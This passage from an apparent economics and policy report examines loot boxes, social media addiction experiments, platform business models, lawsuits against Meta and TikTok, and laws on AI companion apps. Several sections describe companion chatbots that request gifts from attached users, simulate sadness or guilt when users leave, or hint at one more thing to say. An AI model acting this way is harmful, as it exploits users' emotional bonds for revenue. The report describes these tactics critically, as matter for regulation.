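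In the pooled data, spending had a correlation of 0.34 with problem gambling but almost none (0.02) with earnings. This contradicts game companies' suggestion that high spenders are simply people who can afford it. In a later survey of 16,000 British gamers, Close, Spicer and colleagues (2022), in *Loot box engagement*, found that lower earners spent a larger share of their income on loot boxes, as one would expect if income makes little difference to the amount people spend.

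These figures rely on people's own reports of their spending, gambling and income, and they measure problem gambling rather than regret about loot boxes. Someone with a serious football betting problem may buy loot boxes in moderation, and someone who never gambles may be unable to stop buying them. Roughly two-thirds of the top spenders were not classed as problem gamblers.

### Enjoyment or compulsion

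Amano and Simonov studied what high spenders get for their money. Their data were unusually good because a company gave them complete records of 2.5 million players of a Japanese puzzle game that ran from 2015 to 2019. Players worked through 173 stages with characters they had collected. They earned coins by playing or bought them, and spent most of them on loot boxes, which contained new characters. A loot box normally cost five coins, or about $3 to $6 if the player had bought the coins.

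| | High spenders | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of players | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| Share of revenue | 90% | 10% |
| Share of actions in the game | 10.6% | 89.4% |
| Share of loot box value unrelated to winning | 97% | Just over 10% |

Per person, the high spenders took about eight times as many actions in the game as other players but spent almost 600 times as much, so hours of use were a very poor guide to revenue in this game.

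Spending varied widely among the high spenders. On average, they bought about 316 coins over their whole time in the game, worth roughly $190 to $380, which many people spend on a hobby without regret. One player bought almost 50,000 coins, which would have cost about $30,000 even at the lowest usual price.

The last row of the table is an estimate based on how players behaved. Characters from loot boxes help people win, so players who open the boxes for that reason should play more after getting a rare character. Ordinary players did, but high spenders hardly changed their behaviour once they had a fairly strong collection. Usefulness also doesn't explain when people bought loot boxes. Early in the game, opening one or two was enough to raise the chance of winning by one percentage point. Late in the game it took 50 to 60, which would cost roughly $150 to $185 at a common price for coins,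 yet players opened them at about the same rate.

Amano and Simonov used such patterns to estimate how much each group valued the game and the loot boxes. High spenders got 2.7 times as much value as other players from playing, but about 90 times as much from loot boxes. They seem to want the loot boxes themselves, which counts against the industry's argument that high spenders pay because they are deeply absorbed in the game.

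This doesn't show that their spending is compulsive. Amano and Simonov call the value unrelated to winning a "direct thrill", but their estimate includes every reason to open a loot box other than winning, such as enjoying collecting or liking how a character looks. The method also infers value from what people choose, so it counts a purchase as enjoyment even if the player regrets it the next morning.

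One of their estimates fits compulsion fairly well. After opening a loot box, players were more likely to open another, and this effect was about twice as strong among high spenders. A player who does this could be chasing a rare character against their better judgement, or could have saved up to open a whole batch and be enjoying it.

Better evidence would come from letting high spenders set their own spending limits or switch off loot boxes. If many did so, they had probably been spending more than they wanted to.

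### Belgium's ban and China's time limits

Belgium tried to eliminate loot boxes. Its Gaming Commission decided that they counted as gambling under existing law and threatened to prosecute companies that kept selling them (Xiao, *Breaking Ban*). But Xiao found that 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium still sold loot boxes for real money. Belgium's justice minister accepted the finding in August 2022.

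Xiao counted the games that still sold loot boxes but did not measure what Belgians spent on them, so the threat may have reduced sales somewhat even though loot boxes remained available. Even so, when the companies behind most leading games ignore a ban, they gain an advantage over those that comply. Enforcement has remained difficult. According to *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media*, a Belgian court referred a case involving Apple to the EU's Court of Justice in 2025, but the parties soon settled.

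In 2022, however, the Dutch Council of State ruled that player packs in the football game FIFA 22 were not a separate game of chance, because people obtained and used the vast majority of them to play football matches. Amano and Simonov's results suggest that this reasoning suits ordinary players better than high spenders, since the way most packs are used reveals little about the 1.5% of players who may supply most of the money.

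China has limited how long minors may play online games. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, found no sign that such limits reduced heavy play in the segment of the industry they examined. The limits may have worked better in other segments, but a clear legal maximum evidently doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour.

Time limits are also an indirect way to control spending. A company whose revenue comes from draws loses little when people play for fewer hours, as long as high spenders keep buying them. China has separately asked companies to publish the odds of their draws, which addresses the purchase itself.

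### Prices in real money

American and European authorities have focused on what buyers know. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused Cognosphere, the maker of the role-playing game Genshin Impact, of deceiving players about the real cost of its loot boxes and the odds of winning rare prizes. Cognosphere agreed to pay $20 million and to stop children under 16 from buying anything in the game without a parent's consent, according to ICPEN's *FTC takes action against Genshin Impact Game Developer*. The company said many of the allegations were inaccurate, according to a statement quoted in PocketGamer.biz's *Hoyoverse agrees to $20 million settlement with FTC over loot boxes*.

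The settlement also requires that if Cognosphere offers a loot box for virtual currency, it must let players buy the same loot box directly with money, as ESRB's *A Kids Privacy Adventure* explains. Players then see a price in dollars when they decide whether to buy.

In March 2025 the EU's national consumer authorities published principles with a similar aim. CPC Network's *Key principles on in game virtual currencies* (2025) treats spending bought in-game currency as a purchase under European consumer law, just like spending euros. According to Arthur Cox's *EU Consumer Protection* (2025), the authorities expect companies to show prices in real money, to avoid making players exchange one currency for another, and not to sell currency only in bundles that don't match the price of any item in the shop. The principles aren't binding, but they show how the authorities interpret binding consumer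 law.

The European Commission proposed going further in November 2026 with the Digital Fairness Act, which still needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. Petrov (2026) reports in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* that games would have to show the odds of each random draw, let adults switch draws off, and give a real-money price for anything sold for virtual currency. Companies could not count bonus coins to make items look cheaper. If a player paid €10 for 1,000 coins and got 200 more as a bonus, a 500-coin item would have to be shown as €5, not as €4.17, the price with the bonus included.

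Players who see the price of one draw must still work out what a character is likely to cost. Few will calculate from an accurate label such as "1% chance, €2 a draw" that the average cost is €200, or that they have a 37% chance of spending that much without getting the character. A company could easily display both figures. That would help people who underestimate the cost, but it would do little for someone who already knows it and can't stop.

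### Rules for minors

In a survey of nearly 2,500 British children, 45% had spent money on loot boxes, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026). A third of parents lacked a basic understanding of what loot boxes are. This weakens any rule that depends on parental consent, since a parent may approve a purchase without realising that it is a lottery.

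Britain has so far relied on the industry to regulate itself. In 2022 the government said loot boxes were not gambling under British law. It had found an association between loot boxes and gambling harms, but no proof that one caused the other. The industry published its own guidance the following year. New research for the government found that these protections had not been fully effective, and in December 2026 the industry's trade body, Ukie, agreed to a plan that includes better age checks and monitoring.

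The proposed EU law is stricter. It would ban paid random draws and paying to get past difficult stages, both in games directed at minors and in any game where the company knows with reasonable certainty that a player is under 18. Virtual currency would be off by default for minors until a parent approved it. The industry calls the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate", and Germany's trade association objects that it treats a 17-year-old like a 6-year-old.

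The proposal's effect depends largely on which games count as directed at minors. Since June 2026, PEGI, the age-rating system used across Europe, has rated games that sell random draws 16 or higher. Industry groups read the proposal as covering every game rated below 18. Petrov points out that, on this reading, a company would in practice need an 18 rating to keep selling draws, and would still have to refuse them to anyone it knew was under 18.

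If most high spenders are adults, these rules would protect teenagers without much effect on the main source of revenue. A study cited in *Heavy spenders in digital games* found that only 4% of European adolescents spent more than €80 a month. That may be a lot of money for a teenager, but the adults in Close and colleagues' top group could keep spending as before.

### Spending caps

Amano and Simonov used their estimates to compare a complete ban with a cap on spending. If the company changed nothing else, a ban would reduce the value ordinary players got from playing by about a quarter, because they would lose a way to get useful characters. A cap would preserve most of that benefit while stopping the company from profiting from people who overspend. In *Discussion*, Ibnat (2024), an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, called the evidence convincing and said that regulators have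 to weigh the injury from loot boxes against their benefits.

The pooled surveys allow a rough estimate of how much revenue companies would lose under a spending cap. Suppose 100 buyers spend an average of $20 a month, or $2,000 in total, and the top five account for half of that, or $200 each. A cap of $100 a month would reduce those five buyers' combined spending from $1,000 to $500. The company would lose a quarter of its revenue, and the other 95 buyers would be unaffected.

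A spending cap in one game doesn't stop a player from spending in another. It also restricts wealthy collectors who know what they are doing. A limit that buyers set in advance and can't raise on impulse would interfere less with those collectors, but it wouldn't restrain compulsive buyers who never set one.

Companies would also respond to a spending cap. In Amano and Simonov's simulations, making the puzzle game harder brought in more money from high spenders, who needed more characters, but drove away many ordinary players, so the company had little to gain from making it even harder. Under a cap, it would have even less reason to frustrate players, since the high spenders could not pay much more.

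### What carries over to companion apps

Free users cost a companion app more than they cost a game. In the Japanese puzzle game, 98.5% of players supplied a tenth of the revenue and cost the company very little. Suppose a companion app had the same proportions, and each user in that 98.5% talked for 20 hours a month at the two cents an hour used in earlier examples. Each high spender would then have to bring in about $26 a month to cover everyone else's computing, or about $79 if the others talked for 60 hours. A companion app therefore has a stronger reason than a game to press its few high spenders to buy more, or else to limit free use. This difference will shrink as computing gets cheaper.

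The split between useful and thrilling purchases applies less well to companion apps. A puzzle game has stages to win, which gives ordinary players a practical reason to buy and lets researchers measure that reason. Most companion app purchases have no such purpose. A user may buy a card in Linky because they love the character on it, enjoy the draw or can't stop, and what Amano and Simonov call direct value would cover all three motives. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask users what they wanted, or offer them limits and see who accepted.

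Companion apps are also usually more private than games. Gamers told Close and Lloyd that they bought loot boxes partly to impress people they knew. One man recalled that friends at every sleepover expected to watch someone open player packs. The privacy of companion apps weakens this kind of pressure, but it also makes friends less likely to notice that someone is spending too much.

Some of the remedies would suit companion apps at least as well as games. Showing prices in real money would help users of any app with gems or coins. A spending cap might work better than in games, because someone attached to one character can't buy gifts for that character in another app. But a ban on random draws alone wouldn't affect most companion app revenue. At Talkie and Xingye, for example, draws accounted for at most about 5% of revenue in 2024. A company could also replace the draws with expensive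 gifts at fixed prices.

A time limit would reduce revenue more for a companion app that charges by the message than for a game that sells random draws, so the app's company would have more reason to resist or evade it.

In a companion app, unlike a mobile game, the seller can be a character the customer loves. Close and Lloyd cite research on patents for systems that use what a company knows about a player, such as spending habits and available funds, to steer purchases. A game has to infer such things from behaviour, but a companion app's user may tell the character that it is payday or that they feel guilty about last night's argument. The character could then ask for a present, and refusing would feel more like disappointing someone than closing a shop screen.

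A character that suggests gifts could plausibly sell more than an ordinary shop screen. A company could find out within days by randomly assigning half its users to each. If the character sold more, the company would have a reason to keep the suggestions.

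## Social media: advertising, self-control and the value users place on leaving

A mobile game can earn most of its money from a few people's purchases, but a social network funded by advertising needs many people to keep looking at the screen. Economists have tried to measure how much of their time on social networks users would rather not spend. They have also modeled whether a company would design a less addictive product if its revenue came from users instead of advertisers.

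### Paying people to use their phones less

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults that provides a good measure of unwanted use. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which initially averaged 153 minutes a day in total. When asked about their phone use in general, 42% said they used their phones the right amount and almost everyone else said too much.

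The researchers randomly chose a quarter of participants and paid them to cut back. Over three weeks, these participants earned $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use, up to $150. This equals about $2.50 for each hour of use avoided.

In a separate random assignment, 60% of participants got a tool for setting daily limits on any app. Changes took effect only the next day, so nobody could raise a limit in a moment of temptation. Most could "snooze" a limit to get more time, but many of them had to wait up to 20 minutes first.

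| | Change in daily use of the six apps |
|---|---|
| Three weeks with the bonus | −56 minutes |
| The next three weeks, without it | −19 minutes |
| The three weeks after that | −12 minutes |
| Optional limits, average over twelve weeks | −22 minutes |

The bonus group still used the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit. The limits came with no reward, yet in the final weeks 78% of the people who had the tool still kept limits that would have restricted their original use. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they thought they already used the apps exactly as much as they wanted.

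Participants without the bonus or the limits underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. This error is small compared with those in the invented examples of per-message charging. In DellaVigna and Malmendier's theory of such charges, a company would respond to it by adding only about 27 cents to the price of an hour. New users of a companion app may misjudge their future use much more, since they have no recent use to go by.

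### How 24 minutes became 31%

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the time people spend on these apps. They start with the limits, which cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks, and treat this reduction as the immediate effect of removing self-control problems. This assumption is cautious, because people who snoozed their limits had probably not overcome the whole problem.

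Habit makes the long-run effect larger. From how quickly the bonus's effect faded, the researchers estimated that one minute less a day for three weeks leads to 0.34 minutes less in the next three weeks, 0.10 in the three after that, and so on. If the reduction is permanent, these carry-over effects add up to about 0.49 minutes for each minute. Each of those reductions weakens the habit further, so

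long-run effect = immediate effect ÷ (1 − carry-over) = 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

and 48 minutes is 31% of the original 153.

The bonus can also be used to estimate the dollar value of temptation. If $2.50 an hour cuts use by 56 minutes a day, about $1.09 an hour would cut it by the 24 minutes that people chose to remove with limits. A tax of that size would reduce immediate use to the level participants would have chosen in advance. A companion app that charges by the message can easily cost more than $1.09 an hour, but the company keeps the money, so it still gains when the user fails to stop.

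The 31% measures compulsive use as this report defines it, not the share of people who are addicted. It is also an average, and individuals vary widely. The researchers' model predicts a reduction of less than 10 minutes a day for 26% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. If a network shows advertisements at a steady rate, losing 31% of these hours would cost it about 31% of the revenue they bring in, while a company that charges a flat subscription would lose nothing directly.

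The figure is uncertain for several reasons. The experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when people were using their phones more, and the participants were volunteers. They used other phone apps for roughly half of the time that the limits freed. The limits also became slightly less effective over the twelve weeks, whereas the model predicts that they would become more effective as habits weakened. Still, most of the researchers' alternative calculations gave larger numbers.

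The researchers also guided people through setting limits that matched their own ideal. Before the experiment, only about 5% of those surveyed used an app to limit their phone time. If a company hides an optional limit in its settings, few people will probably use it, even if many would like it once they had it. *Digital addiction evidence and policy implications* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) recommends that policymakers consider measures to help people act on their own long-run preferences.

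### Leaving alone and leaving together

In an earlier experiment, published in 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and two colleagues had people deactivate their Facebook accounts for four weeks. According to *Digital Addiction*, participants spent about an hour less on Facebook each day and their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person up about four places from the middle of a group of 100. The phone bonus raised wellbeing by the same amount, mostly because people could concentrate better, with no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression.

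Few people leave social media, even if leaving would make them slightly better off. One explanation is habit, and another is that everyone else is still there. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested the second explanation with college students who used TikTok and Instagram.

Economists usually value a free service by asking how much they would have to pay someone to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. By that measure, both platforms benefited the students. But a student who leaves alone may miss jokes, plans and gossip, so part of the payment compensates for a loss that the platform creates. When the researchers accounted for this loss to non-users, the platforms' value to the students was negative. On balance, the students would have paid for everyone to leave, themselves included.

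A student might want $50 to quit TikTok for a month while everyone else at their university stays on it, but pay $20 for the whole university, themselves included, to quit together (both amounts are invented). Being the only one without TikTok is $70 worse for this student than a month in which nobody there has it. The student therefore keeps using an app they wish didn't exist, which can happen even to someone with perfect self-control. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

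This trap hardly applies to a private companion. People don't miss social events because they aren't on Replika, and a user who deletes a companion leaves no group behind. Partial exceptions include Character.AI's social feed and forums where users compare their characters. A similar effect could arise, though this is speculation, if companions became so popular that friends had less time for each other. People who would rather have human company might then turn to companions too, and even those who never use the apps would be harmed.

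Users usually struggle to leave a companion because of their bond with it, so they can solve the problem without persuading their friends to quit too. This makes individual limits and cooling-off periods more promising for companion apps than for social networks. It also makes the app's value to a user simpler to measure, because if a user demands $200 to go without a companion for a month, none of that is compensation for being excluded from a group. But the $200 could reflect either enjoyment or dependency, and researchers would have to ask further questions, such as whether the user would pay for a limit, to distinguish the two.

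### When a fee makes an app less addictive

The experiments measure unwanted use but hold the product fixed. Ichihashi and Kim's *Addictive Platforms* (2021) mathematically models how companies design the product. In the model, a more addictive app is worth less to a person overall but makes each further minute more attractive once they have joined. Culverhouse's *How Does Competition Interact with Addictive Social Media Platforms and Their Users?*, a summary from Kim's business school, gives intrusive notifications and feeds full of low-quality content as examples of addictive features.

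An invented example with one company and one user shows the effect of charging.

| | Mild version | Addictive version |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly value of the app to the user | $10 | $2 |
| Hours of use | 20 | 60 |
| Advertising income at 3 cents an hour | $0.60 | $1.80 |
| Highest subscription the user would pay | $10 | $2 |

If advertisers pay, the company earns three times as much from the addictive version, and the user joins because that version is still worth $2 to them. If the user pays, the company earns more from the mild version because it can charge five times as much for it. Ichihashi and Kim find that companies make their products less addictive when they can charge users.

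But users may be worse off with the better app. In the example, a company without competitors charges the full $10 for the mild version, leaving the user with no net benefit, whereas the free, addictive version leaves them $2 better off. Moving to subscriptions here reduces users' hours but doesn't help them.

Competition has two opposite effects in the model. A person who has other apps loses little by refusing an unpleasant one, which pushes companies to offer something better. But companies also compete for the same hours, which pushes them the other way, and this second effect can be the stronger one when attention is scarce.

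Suppose our user has 40 hours a month to spend, and two mild apps share them equally, each earning 60 cents from advertising. If one becomes more addictive and takes 30 of the hours, it earns 90 cents and its rival earns 30 cents. Once the rival copies it, both are back to 20 hours and 60 cents, and the user has two worse apps. A single company that owned both would already have all 40 hours, so it would gain nothing from making either app more addictive. A limit of 20 hours on each app would also remove the reason to make either one more addictive, which fits Ichihashi and Kim's finding that restricting use can reduce addictiveness and benefit users.

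This race is a real possibility among companion apps, since hundreds of them compete for users' time. The result about charging is harder to apply to them, because the fee in the example is for access, whereas a charge per message rewards longer conversations, as advertising does.

The model also assumes rational users, who know what they are joining and stay away if it isn't worth it. That is reasonable for someone choosing between two apps for the first time, but not for someone who downloaded a companion during a bad week and can't give it up six months later. That person might have paid only $2 to start using the addictive version but might now pay $30 to keep it. If addictiveness raises what people will pay to stay, the company can profit from it through subscriptions too. Whether a fee helps therefore depends on whether the company earns mostly from people deciding to join or from people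 who feel unable to leave.

### Advertising to people who trust it too much

A second model supports a more favourable conclusion about subscriptions, for a different reason. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform that mixes entertainment with advertising. Users enjoy the entertainment and learn from the advertisements whether a product would suit them. Some users are fully rational, while others overestimate how informative the advertisements are.

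A platform paid by advertisers profits from showing these naive users many ads. The ads make them too optimistic about the advertised product, so they buy too much of it. Rational users lose too, because the extra demand lets the seller raise its price. Suppose a sleeping aid costs $10 and is worth $12 to a rational user. If advertising convinces enough other people that it is worth $20, the seller can charge $15. At that price, the naive users overpay and the rational user no longer buys it.

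In the model, both groups would therefore be better off if the platform earned its money from subscriptions. But adding a paid plan to the free one makes matters worse if it separates the two groups, because once the sceptical users have moved to the paid plan, the platform can fill the free plan with advertisements without driving them away. Many companion apps have this combination of a few subscribers and a large free audience, though people also stay on a free plan because they can't afford the paid one.

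Competition doesn't solve this problem either. Acemoglu and colleagues find that digital advertising weakens competition between platforms and between the sellers that advertise on them. They show that a tax on digital advertising can improve welfare.

Such a tax could affect a companion app more than a social network. At the invented rates used earlier, an hour of chat earns 3 cents from advertisers and costs 2 cents to compute, so a tax of one third on advertising revenue would leave the app with no profit from an extra hour. A social network would still profit, because showing existing posts costs almost nothing.

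In this model, users are harmed by bad purchases, not by hours spent on the platform or attachment to it. The model supports the worry that companions could recommend products to people who trust them, but it can't show whether a subscription would make a companion easier to leave.

### Subscriptions that still reward time

Both models treat a subscription as a price for something users value. But a company that charges a flat fee can still gain from extra use if that use makes subscribers more likely to renew. A streaming service such as Netflix could have the same reason as a companion app to keep people using it, even without ad revenue.

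Under the retention formula given earlier, raising monthly retention from 95% to 96% would add five months to the average subscription, or $50 in revenue per subscriber at $10 a month. Streaming more video to a subscriber's television costs far less than $50.

Viewing could also predict renewal without causing it, because people watch more of a service they like. A company would then gain little from autoplay or cliffhangers and more from better programmes. It can test this by randomly switching such features off for some subscribers and comparing renewal rates. Chai's experiments with companions point in a similar direction, since the replies that lengthened conversations most were not the ones that brought the most people back.

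A direct test of the two models would have to change how a company earns money and then observe how the company changes its product. Changing only the number of advertisements answers a narrower question. *Essays on Economics of Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2025) studies advertising load as a demand on users' attention that works like a price. If users respond to more advertisements by leaving sooner, a platform that shows more of them could earn more money from less use. Heavy advertising would then limit use, much as a price per message can, without making the product itself any less compulsive.

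### American cases against Meta and YouTube

Courts and regulators have so far paid more attention to the design of social media than to how it earns money. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google were negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for Instagram and YouTube, and had failed to warn users of the risks. It awarded $6 million, according to Scientific American. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and in July Meta appealed (Associated Press, 2026).

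In August, a week into the trial of a much larger case, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, which had accused it of designing Instagram and Facebook to drive compulsive use by children and teenagers. Meta denied the allegations. A judge approved the settlement the same day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), which examined the court documents. Texas reached a separate agreement worth more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

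Under the main settlement, users under 18 can spend two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined, and cannot use either app from midnight to 6am. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, silence most notifications at night and during school hours, and hide like counts. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), teenagers will also be able to choose a feed without personalised recommendations.

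These rules restrict features and hours, but Meta can still sell advertising during the two hours, so an extra minute within the limit is worth as much as before. Time spent messaging or watching videos of at least 22 minutes doesn't count towards the limit. PPC Land points out that this gives Meta a reason to move teenagers, and the advertisements they see, towards long videos.

Meta will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion, most of it in instalments over ten years. Even the higher figure averages less than 1% a year of its 2025 revenue, which PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) puts at $201 billion. Because the amount doesn't depend on how long people use the apps from now on, the payments don't change what Meta earns from each additional hour of use, though they may deter other companies by showing what a lawsuit can cost.

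About $5 billion of the total is due only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube come under equivalent limits and further conditions about payments by those companies are met. Equivalent limits on those companies would also tighten Meta's own, to one hour a day on each app and a longer block at night. Requiring limits on rivals makes sense in light of Ichihashi and Kim's model, because when only one platform is limited, the others can compete for the hours users no longer spend there.

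The same clause could cover new competitors that become popular with teenagers, but it excludes products whose main purpose is an AI chatbot. A teenager who reaches Instagram's limit can open a companion app instead, and the settlement doesn't require that app to have a matching limit.

New Mexico took its own case to trial. A jury imposed $375 million in penalties in March, and in August a court ordered another $567 million and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, according to PPC Land. That is about three hours a day, an hour more than in the settlement. Lawsuits by private plaintiffs and school districts continue.

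### European action on TikTok's feed

The Digital Services Act makes large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. Under the Act, the European Commission issued preliminary findings in February 2026 that TikTok's infinite scroll and related features could push people into "autopilot mode", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. The Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook in July.

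In November the Commission went further and challenged how TikTok chooses videos. It wants the company to stop relying on viewing time to recommend videos and to give more weight to preferences that users state explicitly, according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. TikTok called the findings, which are not final, "fundamentally inaccurate".

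A Commission official said the investigation was addressing "a business model" built mainly on engagement, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026). The demand comes closer to revenue than a ban on infinite scroll, because it concerns the measure that the system optimises. But TikTok could still sell advertising by the view and would earn more when people watched for longer. It would have to find other ways to keep them watching, some of which users might want.

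TikTok could face a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue. If the Commission used the revenue of its parent company, ByteDance, and that reached the $186 billion ByteDance reportedly hoped for in 2025, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion. Unlike the fixed American payments, this maximum rises with the company's revenue, whether or not that revenue comes from compulsive use.

For a companion app, the equivalent of the November demand would be a rule against choosing replies to keep users writing. A subscription app could probably follow it without losing much revenue, since Chai achieved most of its retention gain just by avoiding replies that users reject. An app that charged per message would lose more.

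## Laws on companion apps and the revenue each one touches

The American companion laws in force in December 2026 mainly require companies to tell users they are talking to software and to refer suicidal users to crisis services. Neither duty costs a companion app much revenue. State rules that could cost more start in 2027 and mostly protect minors. China already has rules that cover adults too, but their wording is broad.

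*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve state laws that existed at the start of September. California and New York have each since enacted a second, stricter law.

| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | Users covered |
|---|---|---|
| New York, first law (Article 47) | In force since November 2025 | Everyone |
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Everyone, with extra duties for known minors |
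| Hawaii | In force | Everyone, with extra duties for minors |
| China, interim measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | Everyone, with extra rules for minors |
| New York, second law (S9051B) | Signed, starts 1 January 2027 | Minors and anyone whose age is unchecked |
| Nine other states | Passed, start in 2027 | Everyone, with extra duties for minors in eight |
| California, Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Signed, main duties start 1 July 2027 | Mainly minors |
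| EU, Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Consumers, with stricter rules for minors |
| United States, GUARD Act | Proposed | Mainly minors |

### Break reminders and time limits

Under SB 243, a company must remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). New York's first law requires a notice to every user at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, but the notice only has to say that the user isn't communicating with a human (New York State Senate, *Section 1702*, 2025).

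These notices probably cost companies almost nothing. Character.AI reported that its active users spend two hours a day on the app, so a typical user would never reach the three-hour notice, even by chatting for all of that time in one sitting.

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. According to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the law will limit a child's account by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits.

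The limit's effect on revenue depends on how the company charges. Suppose a teenager talks to the app for four hours a day and the limit cuts that to two. The table uses the invented prices from the first worked example and assumes that retention and purchases stay the same.

| Way of charging | Monthly profit at four hours a day | Monthly profit at two hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription, $10 a month | $7.60 | $8.80 |
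| Advertising, $0.03 an hour | $1.20 | $0.60 |
| Messages, $0.30 an hour | $33.60 | $16.80 |
| Virtual goods, $3 a month on average | $0.60 | $1.80 |

A company that charges by the message loses the most revenue when teenagers' use is limited. A subscription company still collects its fee and spends less on computing, unless the limit makes the teenager cancel. An app that loses message revenue could therefore switch teenagers to a monthly plan.

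The two-hour daily limit counts only time spent chatting. A company could move teenagers who reach it to a social feed, a puzzle game or a card shop, where it can still sell advertisements and coins without paying to generate replies. The limit also applies to each company separately, so a teenager using apps from three companies could chat for six hours a day.

The timetable also appears to leave a gap. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the new law repeals SB 243's rules for minors. The repeal takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the time limits don't start until 1 July, so for six months California would have neither the old break reminder nor the new limits.

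### Goodbyes, notifications and cancellation

Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks or suggesting that a child needs to return often. The chatbot also must not express romantic interest in the child, claim a special understanding of them, or encourage them to rely on it for emotional support.

New York's second law bans twelve categories of features for minors. They include emotional appeals, flattery and any suggestion that the AI has a relationship with the user, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave them, which makes the users feel guilty and keeps them talking. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot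 Features for Minors* (2026).

These rules cover some of the replies in the goodbye experiments more clearly than others. A character that claims to need the user is making an emotional appeal. But if a character hints that it has one more thing to say, a company could argue that the hint arouses curiosity and neither appeals to emotion nor discourages a break. That hint kept people longest and didn't make readers more likely to want to quit. A company could therefore comply with a narrow reading of both laws by dropping replies that use guilt and keeping the hint.

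If regulators read the rules broadly, apps that charge by the message could lose the most revenue, because they earn money from every reply after a user says goodbye.

Adam's Law also requires apps to turn off push notifications and long-term memory for children by default. Notifications matter most to apps funded by advertising, which gain from frequent visits. Turning off memory affects apps that charge for it, such as Replika and Tipsy Chat, though it also lowers the cost of computing replies. New York's law has a related restriction on using personal information to foster engagement, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*.

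China's interim measures forbid companies from making it a goal of their service to control users psychologically or to induce addiction and dependence, according to 虎嗅. The December 2025 draft of the measures also required an easy way to leave and prohibited companies from obstructing users who tried. The ban on these goals could in principle affect every way of charging, but violations may be hard to prove because, as Chai's method shows, a company can train replies for retention without anyone there choosing dependence as a goal.

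The American companion laws do much less to regulate how users cancel a subscription. Adam's Law bans dark patterns only in the safety controls it requires. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a general federal law from 2010, requires online sellers to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote a more detailed "click to cancel" rule, but an appeals court struck it down in July 2025.

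Easier cancellation would mainly reduce subscription income, especially from people who have forgotten they are subscribed. A company could respond by selling yearly plans or prepaid credits, since users who have already paid have no upcoming charge to cancel for a while.

### Rewards and random draws

California came close to regulating rewards directly. SB 243, which Senator Steve Padilla introduced in 2025, originally required reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving minors rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions" or from encouraging more engagement, usage or responses. Legislators later extended this clause to users of all ages, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) show.

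*SB 243*, an analysis by the California Legislature, calls the first part a ban on a "variable reinforcement schedule", the psychological term for rewards whose timing the recipient can't predict, as on a slot machine. Linky's random card draws follow such a schedule, though the company could have argued that its shop supplied the reward, not the chatbot. The second part could have covered daily coins, relationship levels, notifications and even a character that asks too many questions. It would have affected every way of charging to some degree.

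Amendments on 4 September 2025 removed the whole clause on rewards, dropped independent audits and limited the three-hour reminder to known minors. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025) quotes a letter from the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that withdrew its support over the amendments. The group objected to weaker protections for minors, exemptions for products such as video games, the loss of audits and a delay in reporting. It didn't mention rewards, although the rewards clause was the one most likely to reduce revenue.

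The idea came back in 2026, when the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked legislators to amend Adam's Law to ban unpredictable rewards for children, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The final text does not include the ban.

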